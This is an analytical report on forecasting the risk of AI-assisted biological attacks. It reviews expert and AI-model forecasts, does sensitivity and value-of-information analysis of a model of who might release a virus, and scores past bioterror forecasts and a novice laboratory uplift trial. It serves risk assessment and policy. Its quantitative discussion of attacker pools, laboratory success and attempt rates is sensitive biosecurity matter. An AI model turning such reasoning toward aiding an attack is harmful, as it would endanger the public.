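Most of the gap probably comes from differences in what the estimates count. The category covers cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something like privacy or democracy. A wave of cyberattacks could qualify without killing anyone. If an expert added up losses over the five years, just over $20 billion a year would be enough.

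A risk of 0.3% a year comes to about 1.5% over five years. If the Delphi experts had agreed with the 2025 survey about epidemics, biology would account for only about 1.5 of their 21 percentage points, and about 7 even at the conditional rate of 1.5% a year.

The method may also have pushed the number up. Saeri and colleagues report means instead of medians, so a few very high answers could have raised the figure. The experts also had to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Somebody with no idea what to expect might split the points evenly, which would put 20% on catastrophe. This may partly explain why none of the 24 risks fell below 5%, even with measures in place to reduce them.

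The participants were specialists in AI risk who rated only the areas in which they reported expertise. Eighty-four reported expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, but they did not have to know any biology. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such specialists may be more worried than other people and less accurate than experienced forecasters. They note that forecasting tournaments produced far lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for catastrophes that kill 800 million people rather than one million. They describe their own figures as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies.

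Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the results in a story about biological weapons, giving a 12% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities and "another 12%" from AI-enabled weapons. A reader could easily mistake the second figure for the risk of a biological attack, or wrongly add the two together. The categories overlap, and Saeri and colleagues write that AI help with a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

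Combining all the risks into one probability would be an even bigger mistake. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they did not ask about the combined risk and the same developments could cause several of the catastrophes. The study is useful for comparing broad areas of concern, but it doesn't estimate biological risk.

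### Forecasts by AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook, launched in September 2026, replaces the human panel with four AI models. It uses the highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard shows the median of the four forecasts, which is the average of the middle two.

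The forecasts for human-caused epidemics measure something different from the 2025 survey's 0.3%. They cover cumulative harm from AI-related incidents, so several smaller outbreaks could together reach a threshold that none would reach alone. Economic damage can also count in place of deaths, with $2.2 million equivalent to one death.

The models' median forecast for an event of any kind that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.04% within twelve months and 1.1% by the end of 2030. A human-caused epidemic on that scale would be one such event, so the forecast for it can't be higher if the models' forecasts are consistent. The 0.04% is the same as the average yearly rate implied by the biorisk experts' answers in 2022 and about four times the superforecasters' rate, though both of those rates covered only engineered pathogens.

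For longer periods, the models' estimates are higher than people's. The models gave an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, while the experts on the Institute's human panel gave 4.2% when asked a similar question in May and June. For catastrophes caused by AI, the figures were 6% and 2%. Estimates also varied between models. Opus 5 put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra put it at 7.5%.

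The main argument for taking these forecasts seriously is that AI models have become very good at forecasting. In July 2026, one of them matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Institute's own benchmark. Few experts would repeat a survey of 5 to 15 hours every week, but the Institute can ask models again as the news changes. It can also ask them about many more events, periods and levels of harm than it could ask a human panel.

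But a benchmark can only score forecasts of events whose outcomes people already know, and it is a weak test of forecasts with very small probabilities. One common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. If an epidemic does not happen, a forecast of 0.3% gets a penalty of 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5% gets 0.000225. Ordinary questions produce penalties hundreds or thousands of times larger, so a model could be wrong by a factor of five about rare events and still match the superforecasters overall.

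The four forecasts are also less independent than they seem. Two companies made all four models, and the models can find the same published estimates online, including those from the Institute's surveys. If the models gave 0.3% for an epidemic, they might have reached that number by reasoning or found it in a search.

The weekly updates are also hard to interpret because the four models can change. When a company releases a better model, it may replace one of them, and the median can move even if nothing about the risk has changed. Suppose the four forecasts were 1.5%, 5.5%, 6.5% and 7.5%, with a median of 6%. Replacing the model that forecast 1.5% with one that forecasts 8% would raise the median to 7%. Readers have to follow each model's forecasts separately to tell whether the median moved because the forecasts changed or because a model was replaced.

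The Institute also asks for conditional forecasts, which should be read with the same care as the experts' answers. In September the models forecast what the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be six months later. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise the median from 0.47% to about 0.67%. A slightly higher score next March would be a sign of faster progress over the following years, though it would hardly be dangerous in itself.

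## Which uncertain inputs move the answer most?

The lone-wolf model's baseline estimate is 0.15% a year, with a 90% credible interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. The interval shows how unsure Righetti is, and sensitivity analysis can show which inputs are responsible. The simplest method is to change one input, keep the others fixed, and record how far the result moves. Changing several together shows whether they strengthen each other's effects. A global analysis involves varying every input across its whole range at once and calculating how much of the spread in the results comes from each.

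Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) warn in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* that analysts often choose a sensitivity measure out of habit, although each measure defines an important input differently. One common measure is easy to calculate by hand for a model that only multiplies its inputs.

### The range for biology PhDs

In Righetti's model, the yearly chance that a biology PhD releases a virus is the product of four inputs: the number of people, laboratory success, operational success and the rate of trying. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. If the inputs are independent and log-normal, the variances of their logarithms add, and every 90% range spans 3.29 standard deviations on the logarithmic scale. The width of the result's 90% range on that scale is therefore the square root of the sum of the inputs' squared widths.

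The number of PhDs runs from 40,000 to 400,000, which is tenfold, or one power of ten. The rate of trying runs from 0.03 to 3 per million a year, or two powers of ten. Combining all four widths gives:

√(1.0² + 1.0² + 0.4² + 2.0²) ≈ 2.5

The result should therefore span about 2.5 powers of ten, or roughly 300-fold, which matches the range Righetti reports, 0.02% to 6%. The middle of the calculated range, 0.38%, is also close to the reported 0.35%.

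The table shows how far each input moves the result by itself and how much of the variance it accounts for.

| Input | 90% range | Width in powers of ten | Yearly chance of a release, other inputs at their midpoints | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of PhDs | 40,000 to 400,000 | 1.0 | 0.12% to 1.2% | 16% |
| Laboratory success | 5% to 50% | 1.0 | 0.12% to 1.2% | 16% |
| Operational success | 40% to 100% | 0.4 | 0.24% to 0.6% | 3% |
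| Rate of trying | 0.03 to 3 per million | 2.0 | 0.04% to 3.8% | 65% |

The estimate's uncertainty comes mostly from how often people attempt an attack. The range for this input is twice as wide as the range for laboratory success. Because an input's share of the variance is proportional to the square of its range's width, the attempt rate accounts for four times as much of the variance as laboratory success does.

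Multiplying the four lowest values, and then the four highest, would give a much wider range, from 0.0024% to 60%. But if the inputs are independent, the chance that all four are above the tops of their ranges is about six in a million.

### How firm is the ranking?

The ranking is different for science graduates. Righetti's range for their chance of laboratory success is much wider, from 0.1% to 4%, and accounts for about 34% of the variance. The rate of trying accounts for 52%. Laboratory evidence is therefore more useful for graduates, who are the largest source of risk in the coaching scenario, than for PhDs.

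An input can also look unimportant because its estimated range is too narrow. Righetti puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 10% to 40%, and this range accounts for about 6% of the variance in the chance of an epidemic started by a PhD. But Righetti lists the viability of pathogens among the inputs with the weakest evidence, and survey respondents split into two camps over whether a suitable virus design exists. Putting the probability that one exists at 5% or 95% would imply a 2% or 38% chance that a release becomes an epidemic. A range of 2% to 38% would raise this input's share of the variance from 6% to 21%.

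The calculation assumes that its inputs are independent, but laboratory success and the rate of trying may be correlated. Evidence that PhDs are more capable than expected might also suggest that more of them would try, in which case high values of both would tend to occur together. A correlation of 0.5 would widen the PhD range from 300-fold to about 700-fold.

The total for all three groups runs from 0.1% to 8%, and this range depends on a similar assumption, that the groups' rates of trying vary independently. The range is eightyfold, narrower than the range for PhDs alone, because the total can be very low only if all three groups turn out to be harmless. If their rates rise and fall together, as they might in a wave of terrorism, all three are more likely to be harmless at once, and the range for the total should be wider.

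Expected deaths also depend on how many people an epidemic kills. Righetti's range for this, 100,000 to 10 million, adds another two powers of ten to the uncertainty. The rate of trying and the death toll would then each account for 38% of the variance on the PhD route. Straub and colleagues distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. They recommend averaging over chance first in many cases, since no research can reduce it. If Righetti's range mostly reflects differences between epidemics, it should be averaged over first, and the rate of trying again accounts for about 61% of the variance.

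The ranking also depends on whether the question is how many times AI multiplies the risk or how many percentage points it adds. If every group were ten times as likely to try, the baseline and the coaching scenario would both be about ten times as high. AI would still multiply the risk by seven, but the increase in percentage points would be about ten times as large. The multiplier depends on how the groups' rates compare with one another, while the increase also depends on their absolute level. SaferAI's report on cyberattacks makes a related distinction, analyzing separately how much each factor contributes to the increase from AI and to the uncertainty.

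### Inputs that strengthen each other

Righetti also varied two inputs for graduates in the simulation. Raising only their laboratory success rate to 10% left expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only their rate of attempts to one per million left expected deaths below 33,000 a year. With both changes, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year.

Because the model multiplies its inputs, raising two of them together adds more expected deaths than the sum of raising each alone. In the baseline, graduates account for about 780 expected deaths a year. By hand calculation, making them ten times as successful in the laboratory adds about 7,000, and making them 33 times as likely to try adds about 25,000. These separate increases sum to 32,000, but making both changes together multiplies the 780 by 333 and adds about 260,000.

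Both values are above Righetti's baseline ranges, and together they imply that a graduate would release a virus about every two years. The combination is still not far-fetched in a world with more capable AI, because the coaching scenario already assumes 11% laboratory success, and one per million is the top of the median superforecaster's range for the rate at which graduates try.

Interactions also change the ranking for PhDs if we measure the spread in percentage points instead of powers of ten. The rate of trying then accounts for 31% of the variance on its own, and the individual effects of the other three inputs add up to about 7%. The remaining 62% comes from interactions between inputs, because the highest results occur when several inputs are high at once.

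### What eleven reviewers thought

Righetti chose the six experts for their differing published positions, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the five superforecasters. In March and April 2025, after reading the draft, all eleven reviewers gave a low and a high value for every input. They then saw what the model calculated from their answers and could give a different final estimate. Finally, they saw a summary of the group's answers and reasons and could revise their own. Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on their forecasts.

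The next table compares the median answers of the six experts with Righetti's estimates.

| Quantity | Righetti, baseline | Righetti, coaching | Median expert, baseline | Median expert, coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 | 75,000 | 350,000 |
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |

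The experts started from a slightly higher probability than Righetti but thought AI would make less difference. Their figures also look inconsistent, because the probability triples but expected deaths rise only 1.4-fold, even though the scenario does not make epidemics any deadlier. This can happen because each figure is a separate median, and the person who gives the median answer to one question may not give it to the next.

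Some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same input did not overlap, so at least one of those ranges must miss the true value. Each reviewer had put the chance of their own range missing at only 10%. The reviewers also disagreed about whether education raises or lowers the rate of trying, the input that matters most. Four argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicalised, and two argued that they are more likely to.

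Uncertainty also grew with each step of the estimate. Righetti notes that the reviewers' ranges were about 10-fold for the number of people, 100-fold for the probability of an epidemic and 1,000-fold for expected deaths. The last increase is consistent with the square-root rule. The baseline probability ranged from 0.01% to 1% a year, which is 100-fold. Combining this with an independent 100-fold range for deaths per epidemic gives a range of about 680-fold, which matches the reviewers' range of 100 to 68,000 expected deaths a year.

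One reviewer objected to the step-by-step method itself, saying "I lose track of what I think as I work through". Asking for a final estimate as well as the inputs lets people correct for this, but also makes it harder to tell which assumption explains their answer.

### Averaging people who disagree

The method researchers use to combine forecasts can affect the result as much as their choice of forecasters. If five forecasters give annual probabilities of 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%, the median is 0.1% and the arithmetic mean is 1.13%. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is 0.17%. The choice of method alone can therefore change the group's estimate by a factor of about 11.

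Each method is sensitive to different answers. If the highest answer were 20% instead of 5%, the arithmetic mean would rise to 4.1% and the geometric mean to only 0.22%. If the lowest were 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the geometric mean would fall to 0.07%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly move. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero. The median would not change in any of these cases.

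The arithmetic mean is the right choice for someone who considers each forecaster equally likely to be correct and wants the expected number of deaths. It is a poor choice if the highest answer comes from someone who misread the question. The geometric mean makes sense when forecasters are about as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, which is plausible for very small probabilities. The median protects best against mistakes.

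Averaging forecasters' inputs before multiplying them can produce an estimate that none of them believes. Suppose one forecaster thinks 10% of graduates could make a virus and 0.1 per million would try each year, while another thinks 1% could and one per million would try. Both expect 0.01 capable attempts per million graduates a year. The arithmetic means of their inputs are 5.5% and 0.55 per million, which multiply to 0.03 per million, three times what either forecaster expects. Geometric means avoid this problem and give 0.01.

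Righetti combined the reviewers' ranges by taking the median of their low values and the median of their high values. If three people gave ranges of 1 to 3, 10 to 30 and 100 to 300, this method would give 10 to 30, which hides nearly all of their disagreement. Giving each person's whole distribution equal weight would give a range of about 1.2 to 245.

### Dangers that no input represents

All of these calculations vary numbers already in the model, so they can't show how much risk comes from events the model leaves out.

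Righetti's report lists five types of attacker, from individuals without advanced training to teams with budgets of up to $10 billion and probable state support. The model covers only the individuals, although superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected most large biological attacks to come from states. If organised groups and states added 0.3% a year to Righetti's 0.15%, two-thirds of the total risk would come from attackers outside the model, and would remain uncertain even if the risk from individuals were known exactly.

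Another gap is the death toll from agents with no natural counterpart, because the record of natural epidemics would be little help in estimating it. That record is still a rough guide for the discovery scenario, which assumes a virus that could cause an epidemic comparable to COVID-19.

An attacker might also try several routes at once. The model has one figure for operational success, 26% for graduates, and no separate term for a second route. If an attacker could pursue two independent routes with that chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 45%. The same AI capability could also help individuals, organised groups and government programmes at the same time. Anterola and colleagues allow for this by adding up the extra harm from AI across all routes, then multiplying the total by a factor for how the developer releases the AI model. The factor is one for public access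 through a company's service and can be higher for open weights.

The possibility that AI agents do the work themselves is the hardest to represent. Righetti groups people by education, which would matter little if an untrained person could hand the task to an AI system. As an extreme test, suppose everyone in the model had a PhD holder's chances of success in the coaching scenario, 40% in the laboratory and 65% in operations, but nobody became more likely to try. The model would then give about 13% a year. If everyone without a PhD instead tried at the rate in the report's appendix, one person in a billion, the result would fall to 1.4%, so it depends heavily on the rate of trying here too. Neither number is a forecast, because the agents would need laboratory access and governments would presumably respond.

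Even counting people might not work if AI systems operate fully autonomously. In their cyber model, Anterola and colleagues warn that the number of attacks may then depend on what the systems can do instead of on how many attackers there are.

### When is an answer worth having?

An input can move an estimate a lot without affecting what anyone should do. Straub and colleagues give the example of choosing between three Swiss sites for nuclear waste. A geological factor might greatly change the estimated risk of erosion and still leave the same site as the best choice, while a factor with a smaller effect might change the choice. They recommend ranking inputs by the value of information, the expected improvement in the outcome from learning an input before making the decision:

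value of information = expected result if you learn the input and then choose − expected result if you choose now

Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would prevent 80% of the harm from attacks. A government thinks there is a 70% chance that very few people would try to attack, making the expected harm $50 million a year, and a 30% chance that ten times as many would, making it $500 million. On average, the safeguard would prevent $148 million of harm a year, for a net benefit of $48 million. If the government first learned that very few people would try, it would not buy the safeguard, saving $100 million and giving up $40 million in prevented harm. There is a 70% chance of that $60 million net saving, so learning how many people would try is worth $42 million a year.

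If the safeguard cost only $10 million, the government should buy it in either case. Learning the rate would then be worth nothing, even though it would still change the expected harm tenfold.

Real studies are imperfect, and one that identified the right case 80% of the time would be worth about $16 million in the first example. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) subtracts a study's cost from this kind of benefit, so a $20 million study would not be worthwhile if it informed only one year's decision.

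The cyber model gives a similar example with less artificial numbers. Anterola and colleagues estimate that AI-enabled cyberattacks would cause $67.9 billion of harm a year if the public could use the most advanced models and AI gave defenders no help. If defenders stopped 75% of the extra harm from the most common kinds of attack, the estimate would fall to $30.7 billion. If they stopped all of that extra harm, it would fall to $18 billion, still far above the paper's $1 billion reference level. Better data on these defences would therefore change the estimate considerably but not the conclusion about public access. The conclusion about access for vetted users is less secure, because the estimate for that access is within a factor of two of the reference level at the high end of the assumptions.

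Some researchers measure the value of information by how much a finding would reduce uncertainty about a forecast, without specifying a decision. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark built around smaller questions that bear on a larger forecast, uses entropy, which is highest for a probability of 50% and close to zero for very unlikely events:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The value of a smaller question is the entropy of the current forecast minus the average entropy after learning the answer. This measure works poorly for rare catastrophes because entropy doesn't depend on how many lives are at stake. For example, a trial with a 10% chance of raising a forecast from 0.3% to 1.5% and a 90% chance of lowering it to 0.17% has a value of only about 0.002 bits, compared with one bit for learning the result of a coin toss.

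In *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling*, a weekend hackathon project, Marx (2026) tried to automate the ranking. An AI system extracted chains of events that lead to harm from an American biodefence plan, and other AI models merged similar events and supplied the probabilities. Marx then ranked the events by several measures, including how much harm would fall if an event never happened and how valuable it would be to learn its probability. A decline in vaccine effectiveness ranked first on the harm measure but thirteenth on the value of learning its probability.

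The events ranked highest for value of information mostly concerned the response to an outbreak rather than the attacker, perhaps because the source was a biodefence plan. Marx, who is not a biosecurity expert, calls the results preliminary and advises against using them for decisions. The AI models' safety filters also repeatedly blocked biology requests, so the method may leave out some of the most sensitive risks.

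### Which measurements would narrow the range?

The square-root rule can show how much Righetti's ranges would shrink if researchers learned more about one input. The table gives the ratio of the top to the bottom of the 90% range for the yearly chance of a release.

| What researchers learn | Range for PhDs | Range for graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 300-fold | 580-fold |
| Exact number of people | 190-fold | 500-fold |
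| Exact laboratory success | 190-fold | 180-fold |
| Exact operational success | 280-fold | 430-fold |
| Rate of trying to within a tenfold range | 60-fold | 140-fold |
| Exact rate of trying | 30-fold | 80-fold |

A rough measurement of the rate of trying would narrow both ranges more than a perfect measurement of laboratory success. But Righetti expects uncertainty about the rate to be harder to reduce than uncertainty about the other inputs. Intelligence and police agencies have the best chance of reducing it, because they know about plots that never became public. They could publish a count of serious attempts without describing any of them.

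Laboratory trials are more practical. An exact answer from a trial with graduates would cut the range for graduates by more than two-thirds. A trial with PhDs would narrow the range for PhDs less, but PhDs account for most of the baseline risk. A trial that recorded how long people persisted as well as whether they succeeded would be more useful than one that only counted successes, because the model's averages depend on both.

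Authorised tests of synthesis screening could improve the estimate of operational success, though they would narrow the ranges only slightly. They might still be a better investment than their place in the table suggests, because the results could directly change how governments and manufacturers screen orders. Anterola and colleagues point out that most existing AI tests cover the stages of an attack that depend on information, while the later, more physical stages have no agreed tests. If the physical stages are the bottleneck, another test of biological knowledge would barely narrow the estimate, however precise its results.

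## How accurate have forecasts of this kind been?

A forecast of 0.3% a year is almost impossible to score. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 0.97 (0.997^10) if the annual risk were 0.3%, and 0.86 (0.985^10) if it were 1.5%, so they would favour the lower rate by a factor of only 1.13. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would end the decade giving the lower one a 53% chance. It would take about 250 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower rate by twenty to one.

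Until a catastrophe occurs, ordinary scoring rules give the best scores to the forecasters with the lowest estimates, even if higher estimates were more accurate. If the true rate is 1.5% a year, there is an 86% chance of a decade without a catastrophe. After such a decade, a forecaster who said 0.3% would score better than one who said 1.5%, and one who said zero would score better still. A good record on such questions may only mean that a forecaster always gives low numbers.

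Even an epidemic might not show whether a forecast was right if people disagree about the epidemic's origin. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament planned for this by having a panel of experts judge how likely it was that a pathogen had escaped from a laboratory. Williams explains that a panel answer of 30% would count as 0.3 of an event. This is reasonable, but it checks one set of expert judgements against another.

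### Forecasts whose dates have passed

In late 2004 and early 2005, US senator Richard Lugar sent a survey on weapons of mass destruction to 132 security experts, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports a median probability of 10% for a major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" within five years, and 20% within ten. The means were 19.7% and 32.6%. Each median works out to a little over 2% a year, about seven times the 0.3% estimate from 2025, but Lugar's question covered a much broader range of events. "Numerous" could mean far fewer than 100,000 deaths, and the agent did not have to be contagious.

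No such attack happened over the ten years. The median expert had given an 80% chance of no attack, so there is little to criticise in that forecast. A forecaster who put the risk at 0.3% a year would have given a 97% chance of no attack, so the outcome favours the lower rate by only 1.2 to one. The more pessimistic forecasts did worse. Of the 79 people who answered the ten-year question, 32 put the risk of an attack at 40% or more, including four who put it at 97% or more and were clearly wrong.

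Some of the high answers may not have been real estimates. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, noticed a cluster of answers between 50% and 59%. On the ten-year biological question, 14% of answers fell in that range, compared with 9% in the forties and 4% in the sixties. They suspect that many people wrote exactly 50%, which is a common way of saying "I don't know". Eleven answers of 50% would contribute about 7 of the 32.6 percentage points in the mean.

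Booker and colleagues judge the experts' predictions to be poor. They calculate that, if the average five-year estimates were the true rates, three quiet periods in a row would happen about half the time, and conclude that the averages are "no better than flipping a coin". That comparison is misleading. If the true rate were 19.7% per five years, the chance of three quiet periods would be 0.803³, or 52%, so the result is consistent with that estimate. Even four quiet periods, up to 2025, would rule out only five-year estimates above about 53% at the usual 5% significance level.

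A 2009 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk made a similar mistake when it suggested, four years after the survey, that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to be valid. An estimate of 10% can be right even if no attack occurs in those five years.

Righetti's summary also makes the survey look more alarming than the original does. It reports a 50% estimate of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years, but Lugar never asked that question. Lugar wrote that the answers suggested a combined risk "as high as 50%" over five years and up to 70% over ten, but warned that the four risks were not independent. Combining the median estimates as if the risks were independent gives 48% and 67%, which may be how Lugar got the two figures.

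Some old forecasts cannot be scored because of how they were worded. *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says* (Kellerhals, 2008) quotes a commission set up by the US Congress, which considered a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction "more likely than not" by the end of 2013 unless the world acted decisively. No attack on the scale it feared followed, but the commission could reply that the world did act.

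Questions on public forecasting sites are more precise. In Metaculus' *Pandemic series* (2016), 81 people gave a combined forecast of 32% for an attack with a genetically engineered virus by 2020, or about 10% a year. Forecasts on three other Metaculus questions were 29% for reports that a terrorist group had obtained a usable biological weapon sample, 15% for a reported theft of a potential agent in the United States by 2020, and 5% for an attack against crops or livestock.

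None of the four events happened. The forecasts add up to 0.8 expected events. If they were right and the questions were independent, there was a 39% chance that none of the events would happen. Halving every forecast raises that chance to 65%. The crowd's forecasts were probably too high, but these results are only weak evidence of that, because halving the forecasts makes four negative results less than twice as likely.

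The broadest question on Metaculus concerned a "significant" bioterror attack, and 132 people gave it 50%. The web address in Righetti's reference ends in 2020, but the question's title later gave 2025 as the deadline, and Metaculus had still not settled the result in December 2024. The result will be little evidence of the crowd's skill, because a 50% forecast gets the same score either way. In the same series, a question by the Metaculus user Anthony about a "devastating" attack by 2025 had a median forecast of 15%. Much of the difference between the two forecasts must come from how people interpreted "significant" and "devastating".

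If these expired forecasts were wrong, they were too high. That is weak evidence that the 0.3% estimate is also too high, since different people made it and it is already far below the older figures.

### Questions that already have answers

Forecasters also predict intermediate steps, such as test scores and trial results, and these predictions produce usable evidence much sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends regular forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with records of who was accurate.

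The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individually, neither group's forecasters beat a rule that always predicts no change. The Institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about unlikely events, which did not happen. The no-change rule scores well on such questions for the same reason that a forecaster who always says zero would. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, which is a reason to use panel medians like the 0.3%.

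The questions about AI were more revealing. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

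Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Multiplying the ratios in the four rows gives odds of about 65 to one in favour of the experts' forecasts. This overstates the evidence, because fast progress in language models contributed to all four results. But the Olympiad result alone favours the experts by 3.7 to one, which is much stronger evidence than a decade without an epidemic could provide about the yearly risk of one.

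An earlier experiment had a similar outcome. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023, and superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but those of superforecasters were still too low.

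Although forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on computer benchmarks, they expected physical technology to advance faster than it did. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 0.01 million.

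The experts in the 2025 biology survey also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Most expected the AI capabilities in their scenarios to arrive between 2030 and 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, but o3 matched the top virology team within months of the survey.

### Predicting the laboratory trial

The most direct test of forecasters' judgement about AI and biology comes from the eight-week trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group of novices would complete all three core tasks.

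| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and virologists were furthest off. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Perhaps the tasks are so routine for virologists that they forget how hard beginners find them.

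The forecast error for the group without AI could be partly due to chance. Five of the 76 people in that group finished, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 15%, a range that includes the overall forecast of 12%. Chance can't explain the error for the AI group, where only four of 77 people finished, compared with the roughly 21 expected from the 27% forecast.

The virologists better predicted how much difference AI makes, which is the question that matters most for marginal risk. Their two medians imply a 1.3-fold improvement, while the superforecasters' imply a twofold one. Hong and colleagues, who ran the trial, estimated a 1.32-fold improvement for the core tasks, but their interval is wide and includes both forecasts. The ratio of two medians is a crude measure, but it suggests that the virologists mainly overestimated novices rather than AI. In percentage points,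 the superforecasters were slightly closer to the trial result, with a predicted gain of eight points against the virologists' ten.

Parry and colleagues tested differences between groups and found none that were statistically significant. When they repeatedly resampled the respondents, however, superforecasters had the lowest medians and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples. The ranking is therefore probably real, but one trial is weak evidence for trusting superforecasters over virologists in general.

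Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the trial's results and forecast again. Their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. They had also seen one another's forecasts, so the change was not purely a response to the trial.

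Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine several results for a 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models. One was the fivefold uplift that respondents associated with a doubling of risk, in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. Their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7% in that case, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. Experts in the 2025 survey gave almost the same figure, 1.25%, for AI enabling half of all non-experts to make a living virus, which is a much harder task than the trial's. Forecasters may treat any report of 50% success as roughly equally alarming, whatever the task.

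The hypothetical results changed respondents' estimates more than the real one did. Respondents had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, close to the 25% in the fivefold scenario, yet learning that the true figure was 5.2% lowered their median risk estimate by only a third. Some of this difference is reasonable, because the real trial tested models from mid-2025, which everyone expected better ones to replace before 2028, and a strong result with newer models would be more relevant to that year. But some respondents may also have been reluctant to change an estimate they had already given.

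Researchers can test the follow-up survey's predictions by repeating the trial. The median respondent expected 7% of participants with AI to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These rates would be hard to distinguish in a trial of the same size, because each participant with AI would account for 1.3 percentage points. Telling them apart reliably would take about 360 participants with AI, nearly five times as many as in the first trial. A jump to 25% would be easy to detect even at the original size.

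### When the errors point in opposite directions

AI passed the virology test earlier than forecasters expected, and they overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. The two errors come from different panels, but together they suggest that forecasters thought test scores and practical help were more closely connected than they are. The trial used leading models from mid-2025, just after o3 had matched the virologists on the test, and those models gave novices no measurable advantage in completing the core tasks.

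This weakens the case for the conditional 1.5% figure. If the experts expected a system that passed the test to make many more people capable, the trial is a reason to lower the estimate, but it is too limited to justify returning all the way to the baseline.

The errors also push the unconditional forecast in opposite directions. The respondent discussed earlier gave AI a 10% chance of passing the test in time to matter, and so put the yearly risk without a pass at 0.17%. Suppose the evidence persuades this forecaster that a pass raises the risk only to 0.3%, a figure invented for this example.

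| What the forecaster corrects | Chance that AI passes | Risk if it passes | Overall yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Timing only | 100% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Practical help only | 10% | 0.3% | 0.18% |
| Both | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Correcting both errors brings the forecaster's estimate back to 0.3%. Something like this may explain why Parry and colleagues' panel gave the same median as the 2025 experts even though AI had passed the test in between. If so, the medians match only because two large errors happened to offset each other, and better evidence about either one could change the estimate several-fold.

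The mixed record also makes it hard to choose which forecasters to believe. Superforecasters did best on the laboratory trial and worst on AI benchmarks. This fits their general tendency to predict little change, which makes their forecasts more accurate when a technology disappoints than when it advances quickly. It might be sensible to give more weight to AI specialists on when a capability will arrive and to superforecasters on what it will do in practice, but two kinds of evidence are not enough to establish such a rule.

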